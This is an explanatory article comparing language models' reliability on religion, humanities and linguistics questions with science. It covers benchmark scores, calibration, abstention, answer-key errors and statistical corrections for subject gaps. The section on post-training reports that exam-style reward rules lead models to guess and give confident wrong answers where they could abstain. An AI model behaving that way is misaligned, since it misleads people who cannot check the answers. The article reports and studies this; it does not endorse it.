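# Why language models may answer religious, humanities and linguistic questions less reliably than scientific ones

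## What does it mean for a model to be less reliable in one subject than in another?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text and then produces text itself. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them about every subject, and OpenAI counts about 70 million religion-related requests to ChatGPT a week, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026).

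The evidence is mixed for the common hypothesis that language models are strong in science and weak in religion, the humanities and linguistics. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), an experiment on instructions to answer without thinking first, reports four models' scores on MMLU, a widely used collection of four-choice exam questions. All four did better in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) than in the humanities. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, got 83.0% right in STEM and 62.5% in the humanities, a subject gap (the difference between a model's scores in two subject areas) of 20.5 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four, the gap was 10.9 points. *BLUEX v2* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on Brazilian university entrance exams, where 21 models wrote out their answers in Portuguese and averaged 8.52 out of 10 in philosophy but only 7.29 in mathematics.

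Some of the evidence that models answer humanities questions less reliably than scientific ones is weaker than it looks. *HSSBench* (2025), a humanities and social science test that uses images, compares GPT-4.1's score of 42.7% on its own questions with the model's 92.8% on MATH-500, a mathematics test. The two tests also differ in difficulty and format, so the gap between the scores is weak evidence of a difference between subjects.

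### How a model produces an answer

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out which errors to expect from this stage. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so the date must have been in the training text and the model must have retained it. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

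Next, in post-training, developers train the model on example answers and reward it for good ones. The reward may be based on human ratings, or it may be a verifiable reward, given when an automatic check finds the answer correct, for example by comparing a number with the answer key. Kalai and colleagues liken the resulting model to a student taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Most tests of language models use these rules, under which a guess can only help. Developers can change the rules, so they partly control how often a model guesses. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced the number of wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

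A language model can answer a question from memory, using what training stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model. It can also work out the answer by writing intermediate steps first. Or it can use retrieval, in which software fetches source documents and gives them to the model before it answers. A single answer often combines all three.

A model's score depends heavily on how it reaches its answers. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), another test built from Brazilian entrance exams, reports an average of 62.7% in mathematics and 93.9% in the human sciences. Models built to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o3, reached about 94% in mathematics, more than 48 points above the baseline models. Scores in the human sciences had little room to improve because the average was already high.

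Giving models a search tool can change a comparison just as much. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on questions answered from memory and questions answered with search. From memory, Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% right and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. With search, the scores were 83.8% and 73.2%. The two sets contain different questions, and the researchers chose the memory questions to be hard, so search alone does not account for the higher scores. But the gap between the two models shrank from 46 points to 11, and someone who tried them only with search would have little idea how differently they perform without it.

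### What questions in different subjects demand

Five sample questions show how much the work of answering can vary. The scripture and religious law questions come from *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a test of 10,013 questions in Arabic about Islam.

| Subject | Sample question | Answer | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | A car starts from rest and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for 8 seconds. How far does it travel? | 96 metres | Calculation |
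| Scripture | How many verses are in Surah al-Kahf, a chapter of the Quran? | 110 | Exact recall |
| Religious law | A previously married woman wishes to marry without a guardian. What is the ruling? | It depends on the school of law | Recall of rulings, and interpretation |
| History | Why did Constantinople fall to the Ottomans in 1453? | Several defensible accounts | Interpretation of evidence |
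| Linguistics | In Swahili, *ninasoma* means "I am reading", *unasoma* "you are reading" and *nilisoma* "I read" (past tense). How do you say "you read" (past tense)? | *ulisoma* | Inference from examples |

A model that has forgotten the distance formula can derive it from the definition of acceleration, but it can't derive the number 110 in a similar way and has to remember it or look it up. The marriage question belongs to fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, which has four major Sunni schools, each called a madhab. The Hanafi school accepts the marriage as valid and allows the guardian only to object, while the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools do not accept it. Abdelaal and colleagues offered all four rulings as options and counted none as wrong, to see which school a model would pick when none was specified.

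The Swahili question contains everything needed to solve it: *ni-* marks "I", *u-* marks "you", and *-li-* replaces *-na-* for the past. Puzzles from linguistics olympiads, which are contests for school students, work the same way. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) explains that a solver can infer every rule from the examples without outside knowledge of the language. A model trained on a lot of Swahili could recall the word instead of inferring it, so LingOly-TOO, a benchmark of such puzzles, alters the written forms.

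A question's subject does not determine what a model must do to answer it. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) ask for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. That is an engineering question, but a model without documents has to recall the answer, just as it has to recall the verse count. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) finds the same kind of overlap across 1,000 language models. Ability on the STEM questions and ability on the rest correlated at 0.965, where 1 would mean that both sets measure one ability. A small but real difference remained. Names of people, places and things made STEM questions harder, whereas in other subjects they acted as cues that helped models recall the answer.

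### Questions about a language and questions in a language

A model that is "bad at languages" may be unreliable on questions about language, which belong to linguistics, or unreliable when working in a particular language. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses the word "metalanguage" for language about language. One of its examples is an English sentence about Hebrew, "Hebrew has a zero copula in the present tense", which means that Hebrew speakers leave out the word "is". A model could handle that sentence well and still fail on a physics problem written in Hebrew, or the reverse.

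A model may also use a language correctly but be unreliable at formally analyzing it. *Large Linguistic Models* (2023) distinguishes these two abilities and finds that earlier models such as GPT-4 could not do the analysis consistently, though newer models made the ability worth testing.

Schneider and Anastasopoulos describe an experiment in which models judged which of two sentences was grammatical. The experiment covered English, German, Russian, Ukrainian and Korean, and varied the language of the instructions separately from the language of the sentences. The models' judgements depended heavily on the language of the instructions.

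Many tests do not separate knowledge of a subject from the ability to read the language of the questions. *UrduMMLU* (2026) asks questions about Urdu grammar in Urdu, so a low score there could come from weak grammar, weak reading of Urdu, or both. The strongest models came close to full marks in several sciences, also in Urdu, so reading the language cannot have been their main obstacle. Nearly all the capable models scored higher in Islamic studies than in Urdu grammar, and lowest of all in Urdu literature.

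### Benchmarks and the form of the answer

Researchers compare models using benchmarks such as MMLU and UrduMMLU, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Epoch AI's *MMLU* page says the questions involve a mixture of recalling facts, applying definitions and light reasoning, and that scores by discipline can reveal a model's strengths and weaknesses.

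Multiple-choice benchmarks are easy to grade, but the options give away part of the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option with the question removed. It reached 39% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it reached 41%, against 10% for guessing. Abdelaal and colleagues note that a model that recognises the correct ruling among the four options in their test might not produce it without seeing them.

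Someone could cite a published figure to claim either that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is good at Islamic law or that it is poor at it. The model got 78.5% right on the multiple-choice fiqh questions of Abdelaal and colleagues. In *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025), it wrote out rulings in Arabic for each of the four schools, and only 28% of its answers were fully correct, with a further 53% partly correct. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different questions and source books and the second graded more finely.

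### Accuracy, abstention, hallucination rate and calibration

Jackson and colleagues sort answers into four grades. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks the decimal place, and "28.0" is wrong. A reply that the model is not certain of the value counts as abstention, because it states a lack of knowledge instead of giving an answer.

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
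|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 4 | 30 | 6 | 60% | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Model B | 50 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50% | 15 of 50, or 30% |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partly or not at all. Model A has higher accuracy, but Model B has a far lower hallucination rate. Model B also gives half as many wrong answers in total, which may matter more to someone who cannot check them. Real models differ in the same way. In Jackson and colleagues' late-2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied at 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Jackson and colleagues also combine the counts into one index that penalises wrong answers.

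Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, it is well calibrated on them if 45 are right and overconfident if only 35 are. An inaccurate model can still be well calibrated if it gives low confidence to the answers that are likely to be wrong.

### Four things "worse at religion" can mean

The study by Atif and colleagues touches on every sense of "less reliable". They compared each model's answers to 120 questions on worship and family matters, in English and Arabic, with the position of each of the four Sunni schools. The models are now old, so the scores matter less than the kinds of failure.

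The simplest meaning of "less reliable" is less accurate. When Atif and colleagues tested models on religious questions, GPT-4o did best in English, but only 46% of its answers were fully correct. They asked no science questions, so this result can't show whether the model is less accurate in religion than in science.

A model can also make more confident errors. On a tenth of the questions, the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt. In English, GPT-4o never did so under the milder of two such prompts, and about 45% of its answers were wrong. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash abstained on 90% of the questions and got about 1% wrong, so it misled far less, though it was hardly more helpful.

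A model can also perform worse in one language than in another. On the same questions, GPT-4o gave fully correct answers 46% of the time in English but only 28% of the time in Arabic. Outright errors rose by only 2 points, and most of the difference was a rise in partly correct answers. The Arabic grades were also less certain, because human graders agreed with each other less often than they did in English.

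Finally, a particular community can reject an answer. For example, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools of Islamic law prescribe a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, but the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not. If a model says whether Muslims may hold this prayer without naming a school, its answer will be wrong for many of the people who ask.

Objections of this last kind need not concern facts. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of chatbots as spiritual company, separates how accurately a model knows a tradition from whether it brings up religion unprompted and what moral character it shows. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), a university consortium's study of unprompted mentions, put 150 questions about everyday life to 27 models and asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect religion in the answers. For grief and loss, the adults expected it 59% of the time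 and the models mentioned it 16% of the time, according to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026). An answer about grief that leaves out God may contain no false statement. A survey in another country might also have found higher or lower expectations.

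## Do models score lower in the humanities than in the sciences?

It depends on the model and the test. The most useful evidence comes from benchmarks that test many subjects in the same format. On MMLU, most of the models that one researcher tested in spring 2026 scored higher in the humanities than in natural science. On SuperGPQA, a harder test of graduate-level subjects, some models from 2024 and early 2025 scored far higher in science than in history, while others scored far higher in history.

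### Humanities and science on MMLU in 2026

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models from eight families in March and April 2026. It used 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six subject groups, though some models did not complete the full set. Each model picked one of four options and stated its confidence, in a fixed format and without a prompt to reason first. The study focused on confidence, but its data also give accuracy by group. The models averaged 92.2% in the humanities, the highest of the six groups, and 82.8% in the applied and professional group, the lowest. Based on the study's error counts, accuracy was about 87% in natural science and about 85% in formal reasoning, which includes mathematics.

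Thirty of the 33 models scored higher in the humanities than in natural science, by margins from 0.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 24.0 points for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-oss-20B, none of which scored more than 2 points higher in science. The table gives accuracy for six of the models, calculated from Cacioli's error counts.

| Model | Humanities | Natural science | Formal reasoning | Applied and professional | Natural science minus humanities |
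|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 95.9% | 97.4% | 94.3% | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 95.6% | 95.2% | 92.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.6% | 88.8% | 83.6% | 88.4% | −6.8 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 96.0% | 94.4% | 96.8% | 91.2% | −1.6 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 95.2% | 85.9% | 81.6% | 82.0% | −9.3 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 90.0% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 77.2% | +2.0 |

The gap is close to zero for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 7 of 250 humanities questions and 11 of 250 science questions, and a different sample of questions could easily reverse that difference.

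The two Qwen models are versions of the same system, but the Thinking version writes out its reasoning before it answers. It made 8 errors in formal reasoning, compared with 46 for the Instruct version, and 14 in natural science, compared with 35. In the humanities, the Thinking version made 10 errors and the Instruct version made 12. So at least some of the low science scores in Cacioli's data probably come from models that answered without working the problem out first. When the same model reasons first, there may be almost no gap between the sciences and the humanities.

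Cacioli also warns that he uses the six groups for convenience. If "humanities" were a single ability, the subjects in that group should show similar patterns across models. He checked this for confidence discrimination, which is how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The average correlation between subjects was 0.173, whether they were in the same group or different ones. Although he checked confidence rather than accuracy, the result is a good reason not to assume that a high group average holds for each subject in the group.

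### Is law one of the humanities?

*Thinking Inertia* also used MMLU, yet all four of its models did better in STEM than in the humanities. The results probably differ partly because of how law is classified. MMLU groups it with history, philosophy and literature in the humanities, according to CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, while Cacioli lists it as an applied subject with medicine and accounting.

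*The WoW* (2026), a paper about a collection of training text, counts 1,763 law questions among MMLU's 14,042, nearly three times as many as in physics. Of these, 1,534 come from one subject, professional law. Cacioli's humanities group had only 987 questions to draw from, so it can't contain professional law.

Professional law is also hard for models. In *Thinking Inertia*, Qwen3-4B answered between 44.5% and 47.9% of MMLU's professional law questions correctly across four experimental settings, and the larger Qwen3-32B answered between 58.5% and 64.7%. Both did much better in jurisprudence, the theory of law, where Qwen3-32B stayed above 84% in every setting. MMLU's humanities average therefore depends a lot on professional law, which many readers would not consider a humanities subject.

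Moral questions raise the same problem. MMLU counts them as humanities, but Cacioli puts them in a separate group for social and moral subjects, where accuracy works out at about 83%. His humanities average would probably have been lower under MMLU's scheme.

The treatment of law does not explain the whole gap in *Thinking Inertia*. Qwen3-4B scored between 67.8% and 71.1% in philosophy and at least 77.0% in conceptual physics, so it was also weaker in at least one central humanities subject. But whether a subject belongs to the humanities or the sciences was a poor guide to the model's score. It scored between 51.0% and 63.0% in college chemistry, below its philosophy score in every setting, and above 80% on logical fallacies, another humanities subject.

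### MMLU-Pro and overall scores

MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The list of subjects in *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) includes history, philosophy and law, but religion, literature and linguistics have no category of their own.

Recent models do very well on MMLU-Pro. On September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led the testing company Vals AI's ranking, *MMLU Pro* (2026), with 92.38%, only 6.3 points ahead of the model in fiftieth place. Vals AI regards the benchmark as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to separate good models, and no longer runs it on new releases. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from late 2025, still leads another testing firm's ranking, Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, with 89.8%.

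A model can have a high overall score and still be weak in one subject. Vals AI's overall score is the plain average of 14 subject scores. A model that scored 92.38% in every subject would finish on 92.38%, but so would a model with 75% in law and an average of 93.7% in the other 13 subjects. The headline figures that firms and developers usually quote don't include the subject scores, which are needed to tell whether the newest models still have a gap.

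### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was designed to be much harder. It contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Contributors had to try each question on leading models before submitting it. A short-answer question advanced only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model succeeded. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions for expert reviewers to choose from.

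This filter makes the early results by subject hard to interpret. Suppose GPT-4o, one of the models in the filter, knew much more history than mathematics. Contributors would have had to discard more of their history questions, and the questions left in both subjects would be ones GPT-4o had failed. Its scores would be close to zero in both, however large the original difference was. On the text-only questions, GPT-4o scored 2.3% in mathematics and 2.6% in the humanities, which is almost no evidence about which subject it was stronger in.

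The results for models that weren't used to filter the questions are more informative, but they conflict. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, scored 18.6% in mathematics and 5.2% in the humanities, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.1% in mathematics and 10.4% in the humanities. The numbers of questions are small, and o3-mini's 5.2% in the humanities is about ten right answers. Phan and colleagues caution that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress, but o3-mini's 13.4-point gap in favour of mathematics is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

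HLE also tests only some kinds of humanities question. Phan and colleagues excluded open-ended questions, subjective interpretation and questions about what is ethical, because a grader must be able to compare each answer with a key. One sample question gives a verse from Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant sound, according to recent research on a medieval pronunciation tradition. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, mention another that asks for a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. A model could do well on such questions and still write a poor essay on the Psalms, or the reverse.

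Scores have risen a lot since the launch. Claude Fable 5 reached 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions by August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. This is again an overall score, and it depends mainly on mathematics and science. *ReThinker* (2026), which presents a method for improving scientific reasoning, counts 976 mathematics questions in the text-only set, or 45% of the total. No other category has much more than a tenth. A 10-point improvement in mathematics raises the overall score by 4.5 points, but the same improvement in the humanities raises it by about one point at most. A developer could therefore report a large overall gain without any improvement in the humanities.

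Some evidence suggests that models are improving in the humanities too. OpenAI said its deep research agent made its largest gains on HLE in chemistry, the humanities and social sciences, and mathematics (Fortune, 2025). The agent searches the web before it answers, which may account for much of those gains. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* records which questions 19 systems, mostly models from 2025, got right. A researcher with access to the original questions could sort those results by subject to look more closely at later models.

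### Errors in the answer key

Many of HLE's official answers are wrong or doubtful, and the problem is worse in some subjects than in others, which also weakens any comparison on it. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with the help of experts and repeated attempts by several models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

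On the text-only questions, corrections raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 39.0% to 46.8% and GPT-5.2's from 33.4% to 43.3%. Among the corrected questions, scores improved most in physics and in biology and medicine. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a separate study of whether models' reasoning supports their answers, found that 16 of 99 closely examined physics questions had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Scores on the original test therefore probably understate how well models do in physics.

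Nobody can make the same adjustment for the humanities yet. Zhai and colleagues limited their corrections to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle the right answer. They could confirm the answers to fewer than 30% of the humanities and social science questions that did not pass the first check, and they marked most of the others as uncertain. The uncertain answers are not necessarily wrong, since checking some of them would need a specialist or a source that the team did not have. But a model's humanities score on HLE could be too low by an unknown amount.

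Zhai and colleagues' own figures also need some caution. They work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models in their comparison. They also used models' answers as part of the evidence for a correction, which may have favoured answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

### How the gap reverses on SuperGPQA

The clearest evidence that the gap depends on the model comes from *SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a set of 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate-level fields, grouped into 13 disciplines. The five models below date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models can score far higher. The last column is the science score minus the history score, in percentage points.

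| Model | Science | History | Literature and arts | Philosophy | Science minus history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 61.72% | 36.80% | 39.44% | 51.01% | +24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.69% | 55.19% | 52.45% | 63.11% | +8.5 |
| o1 | 61.76% | 60.98% | 55.79% | 61.38% | +0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.02% | 53.56% | 50.42% | 52.45% | −8.5 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 40.67% | 52.52% | 46.72% | 52.74% | −11.9 |

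The common belief that models score lower in the humanities than in the sciences fits o3-mini well but GPT-4o poorly. OpenAI made both models, so the difference isn't simply one between companies. Another OpenAI model, o1, had almost the same science score as o3-mini but scored 24 points higher in history, a gap that could not have been predicted from their science scores alone.

More reasoning widened the gap between o3-mini's science and history scores. When Du and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high, its science score rose by 8.5 points and its history score by 3.9, so the gap grew from 20.3 points to 24.9. They suspect that SuperGPQA questions had leaked into the training data of OpenAI's smaller models, because o1-mini and o3-mini fell behind o1 in most disciplines but held up better in science and engineering. Small models may also have less capacity to store facts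 about history. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, and both could be.

The questions also differ in difficulty between disciplines. Du and colleagues rated 43% of the science questions as hard, but only 3 of the 674 history questions, so o1's score of 61% in both doesn't mean it is equally capable in both. This can't explain the reversal, though, because every model answered the same questions. If the history questions were simply easier, all five models should have benefited, and o3-mini did not.

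It is unclear whether the newest models would reverse in the same way on SuperGPQA. Cacioli's MMLU results suggest that large gaps in favour of science had become rare by spring 2026, but MMLU is a much easier test, and scores near the top of a scale have little room to differ. HLE leaves more room for differences, but its public rankings give only overall scores.

### Differences within the sciences and the humanities

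The SuperGPQA results also show that "science" and "humanities" are poor categories for describing where models are weak. For each discipline, Du and colleagues averaged the scores of the ten models that did best in it.

| Discipline | Average of the ten best models |
|---|---|
| Economics | 58.25% |
| Sociology | 57.83% |
| Law | 56.92% |
| Philosophy | 55.56% |
| Science | 54.52% |
| Medicine | 54.42% |
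| Engineering | 53.93% |
| History | 48.28% |
| Agronomy | 46.97% |
| Literature and arts | 46.94% |

Agronomy, the science of crops and soil, is level with literature and the arts at the bottom. Philosophy is slightly ahead of science, and sociology and economics are further ahead, though sociology has only 143 questions. Law, which was difficult for the Qwen models on MMLU, is near the top. Religious studies is not listed separately because Du and colleagues count it as part of philosophy, so the philosophy average is not a reliable guide to how well these models answer questions about religion.

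Among the ten best models in each discipline, scores also varied most in history, where the top three averaged 58.26% and the bottom three 39.07%. That is a gap of 19 points, compared with 13 in engineering. Du and colleagues attribute the narrower gap partly to models approaching a ceiling in technical subjects, but the engineering average of 54% is far from a ceiling. Their other suggestion, that developers have concentrated on technical subjects, fits the scores better.

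Scores also vary between sciences on tests where models write out their answers. The 21 models in *BLUEX v2* averaged 8.22 out of 10 in biology and 7.42 in physics. In *Alvorada-Bench*, the older Claude 3 Opus scored 70.4% in the natural sciences, while o3 scored 94.5%, slightly above the average of all the models in the human sciences. On the Brazilian exams, o3 at least shows no sign of a weakness in science, but the SuperGPQA results for its smaller relative, o3-mini, show a serious weakness in history.

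## How can a gap between subjects be measured fairly?

DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5 points higher in science than in history on *SuperGPQA*, but some of that gap may come from the questions rather than the model. For example, the science questions might involve more calculation, or the history answer key might contain more mistakes. Researchers can remove or estimate most of these differences, but they cannot fully correct for differences in difficulty.

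### Calculation and recall

About 66.3% of the science questions in *SuperGPQA* need calculation or formal reasoning, compared with 1.0% in history and 0.6% in literature and the arts. A model that calculates well will therefore have an advantage in science even if it knows no more about science than about history. The same happens with people. *Multidimensional Bayesian IRT Model for Hierarchical Latent Structures* (2020) analysed Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM, and found a natural science question that depended heavily on students' maths ability.

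A fair measurement compares questions that require the same kind of work. Using medicine in place of science roughly achieves this, because only 3.3% of medical questions need calculation. The table shows how the gaps of five models change, in percentage points, when medicine replaces science.

| Model | Science minus history | Medicine minus history |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | +24.9 | +14.9 |
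| DeepSeek-R1 | +8.5 | +4.7 |
| o1 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −8.5 | −4.3 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | −11.9 | 0.0 |

The range across the five models shrinks from about 37 points to 19. Calculation probably explains a good part of the disagreement between them, since it helped o3-mini in science and hurt GPT-4o. It doesn't explain all of it, because o3-mini is still almost 15 points weaker in history. Medicine also differs from physics and chemistry in other ways, so a better test would compare recall questions in those sciences with recall questions in history.

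### Questions that earlier models failed

Humanity's Last Exam and some other tests exclude questions that existing models could answer when the tests were developed. This filtering can hide a gap between subjects even in a model that wasn't used for the filtering. Suppose an older model answers 80 of 100 history questions and 50 of 100 physics questions correctly, and the developer keeps only the 20 history questions and 50 physics questions it got wrong. A newer model can answer everything the older one could, plus half of the rest. It scores 90% in history and 75% in physics on the full set, a 15-point gap, but 50% in both subjects on the filtered set.

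Filtering also penalises the models used to do it. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied the rule behind MMLU-Pro, whose developers removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. A model's answer decides the outcome only when exactly four of the other seven are right, in which case a correct answer removes the question. Its vote can therefore never raise its score on the questions that remain. In simulations with MMLU questions, voting lowered a model's score by 6.48 points on a panel of eight and by 1.03 points on a panel of 64.

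The effect on the real MMLU-Pro questions varied between models. Li had results for five of the eight panel models, which lost an average of 1.68 points compared with similar models outside the panel. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points, but Yi-6B gained 1.06. The questions left after filtering were also too hard for weak models. The 31 outside systems that had scored below 40% on the full set scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the remaining questions, where guessing gives 25%. If a model is guessing in every subject, its gap between subjects can't be measured. These figures are for whole tests, so we can't use them to work out how far filtering has changed any published subject gap.

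Researchers knew about the problem before chatbots became common. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warned that filtering can remove whole skills from a test if the filtering model already handles them well. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering changed how models ranked, and that the filtered set could be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filtering model.

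*SuperGPQA* has the same problem, because it used models' answers to flag suspicious questions and remove some easy ones. The models used for flagging included DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its developers gathered a similar number of reference books for each field, but report that science and engineering yielded more questions that met their standards for quality and difficulty. A fair comparison would report how many questions filtering removed from each subject, and the gap between subjects before and after. Exams written for people avoid this problem, as long as nobody uses a model to select questions from them.

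### Correcting for guesses

A score of 60% means less on a test with four options than on a test with ten, because guessing earns more. The usual correction is

corrected score = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where *a* is accuracy and *k* is the number of options. A model that only guesses gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. With four options, 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 46.7%. With ten options, it becomes (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 55.6%. Someone who compared a four-option science test with a ten-option history test could therefore miss a gap of almost 9 points.

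The correction also changes gaps within a single test. *Thinking Inertia* reports that Qwen3-4B scored 83.0% in STEM and 62.5% in the humanities on MMLU. Correcting these scores to 77.3% and 50.0% widens the gap from 20.5 points to 27.3. Both gaps are correct, but only the corrected one is suitable for comparison with a gap from a ten-option test. On *SuperGPQA* the number of options hardly varies by subject, averaging 9.7 in science, 9.6 in history and 8.8 in literature and the arts.

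The formula treats every guess as random, but Chandak and colleagues found that a model can do much better than chance from the answer options alone. If the wrong options are easier to spot in one subject than in another, the formula will not remove that advantage. Written answers would remove it, but they have problems of their own and can give very different results, as they do in Islamic law.

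### Margins of error

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that someone could ask about a subject, and a different selection would give a different score. For two separate sets of questions, the usual 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where *p* is the accuracy in each subject, written as a fraction, and *n* is the number of questions.

For DeepSeek-R1, the science term is 0.6369 × 0.3631 / 9,838, or about 0.00002. The history term is 0.5519 × 0.4481 / 674, or about 0.00037. The square root of their sum is 0.0198, which gives a margin of 3.9 points. The gap is 8.5 points, plus or minus 3.9, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

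In sociology, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.13%, which is 3.4 points higher than in science. But sociology has only 143 questions, and the margin of error on that gap is 7.8 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points in favour of sociology to 4 points in favour of science, so the comparison does not show which subject the model is better at.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller set. Adding thousands of science questions would barely reduce the margin of error in the comparison with history. Cutting that margin to 2 points would take about 3,070 history questions, more than four times the current number. Small samples also limit Cacioli's MMLU results. With 250 questions in each group, Claude Opus 4.7's gap of 1.6 points in favour of the humanities has a margin of 3.3. Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct's gap of 9.3 points, also in favour of the humanities,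 has a margin of 5.1, so it is probably real.

Anyone who searches a long table for gaps needs a stricter standard. The 13 disciplines in *SuperGPQA* form 78 pairs, and about four of these would show a gap larger than the margin of error even if a model were equally good at every discipline. The margin also accounts only for chance in the selection of questions, so a biased comparison can still have a very small margin.

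### Differences in difficulty

If history questions are harder than science questions, a model can score lower in history without being worse at it. But how hard a question is can depend on the model. *SuperGPQA* labels each question easy, middle or hard, based partly on expert judgement and partly on how well models answered. GPT-4o scores 56.8% on the easy questions and 23.5% on the hard ones, while o3-mini, at high effort, scores 53.1% on the easy questions and 56.2% on the hard ones. The easy label is much more common in history than in science, so o3-mini's higher score on hard questions may partly reflect its weakness in history. Either way, matching science and history questions by label wouldn't make them equally hard for o3-mini.

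A human baseline gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on models. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) tested three models on the 2022 ENEM, and they did very well in the humanities but less well in natural science and maths. Brazilian students also do worse in maths and natural science than in their other subjects. Suppose students average 60% in the humanities and 40% in maths, while a model scores 90% and 75%. The model scores 15 points higher in the humanities than in maths, but it beats the students by 30 points in the humanities and 35 in maths, so relative to them it is slightly stronger in maths.

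Human baselines stop working when models approach full marks. In *Alvorada-Bench*, all 20 models beat the students in the humanities, natural science and languages on the 2024 exam, and o3 got every language question right, so even a better model could not have had a larger lead in languages. The baseline also depends on which people are tested. Students may do badly in maths because their schools teach it badly, and engineers would give a very different baseline. *Multidimensional Bayesian IRT Model for Hierarchical Latent Structures* reports a correlation of 0.67 between students' estimated abilities in the humanities and natural science on the 2017 exam, so many students were clearly better at one than at the other.

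Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Software starts from a table of who got which question right and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. More complex versions add how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and how often a weak one guesses correctly. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the method because ordinary accuracy treats every question alike, whereas a right answer to a hard question should affect an ability estimate differently from a right answer to an easy one.

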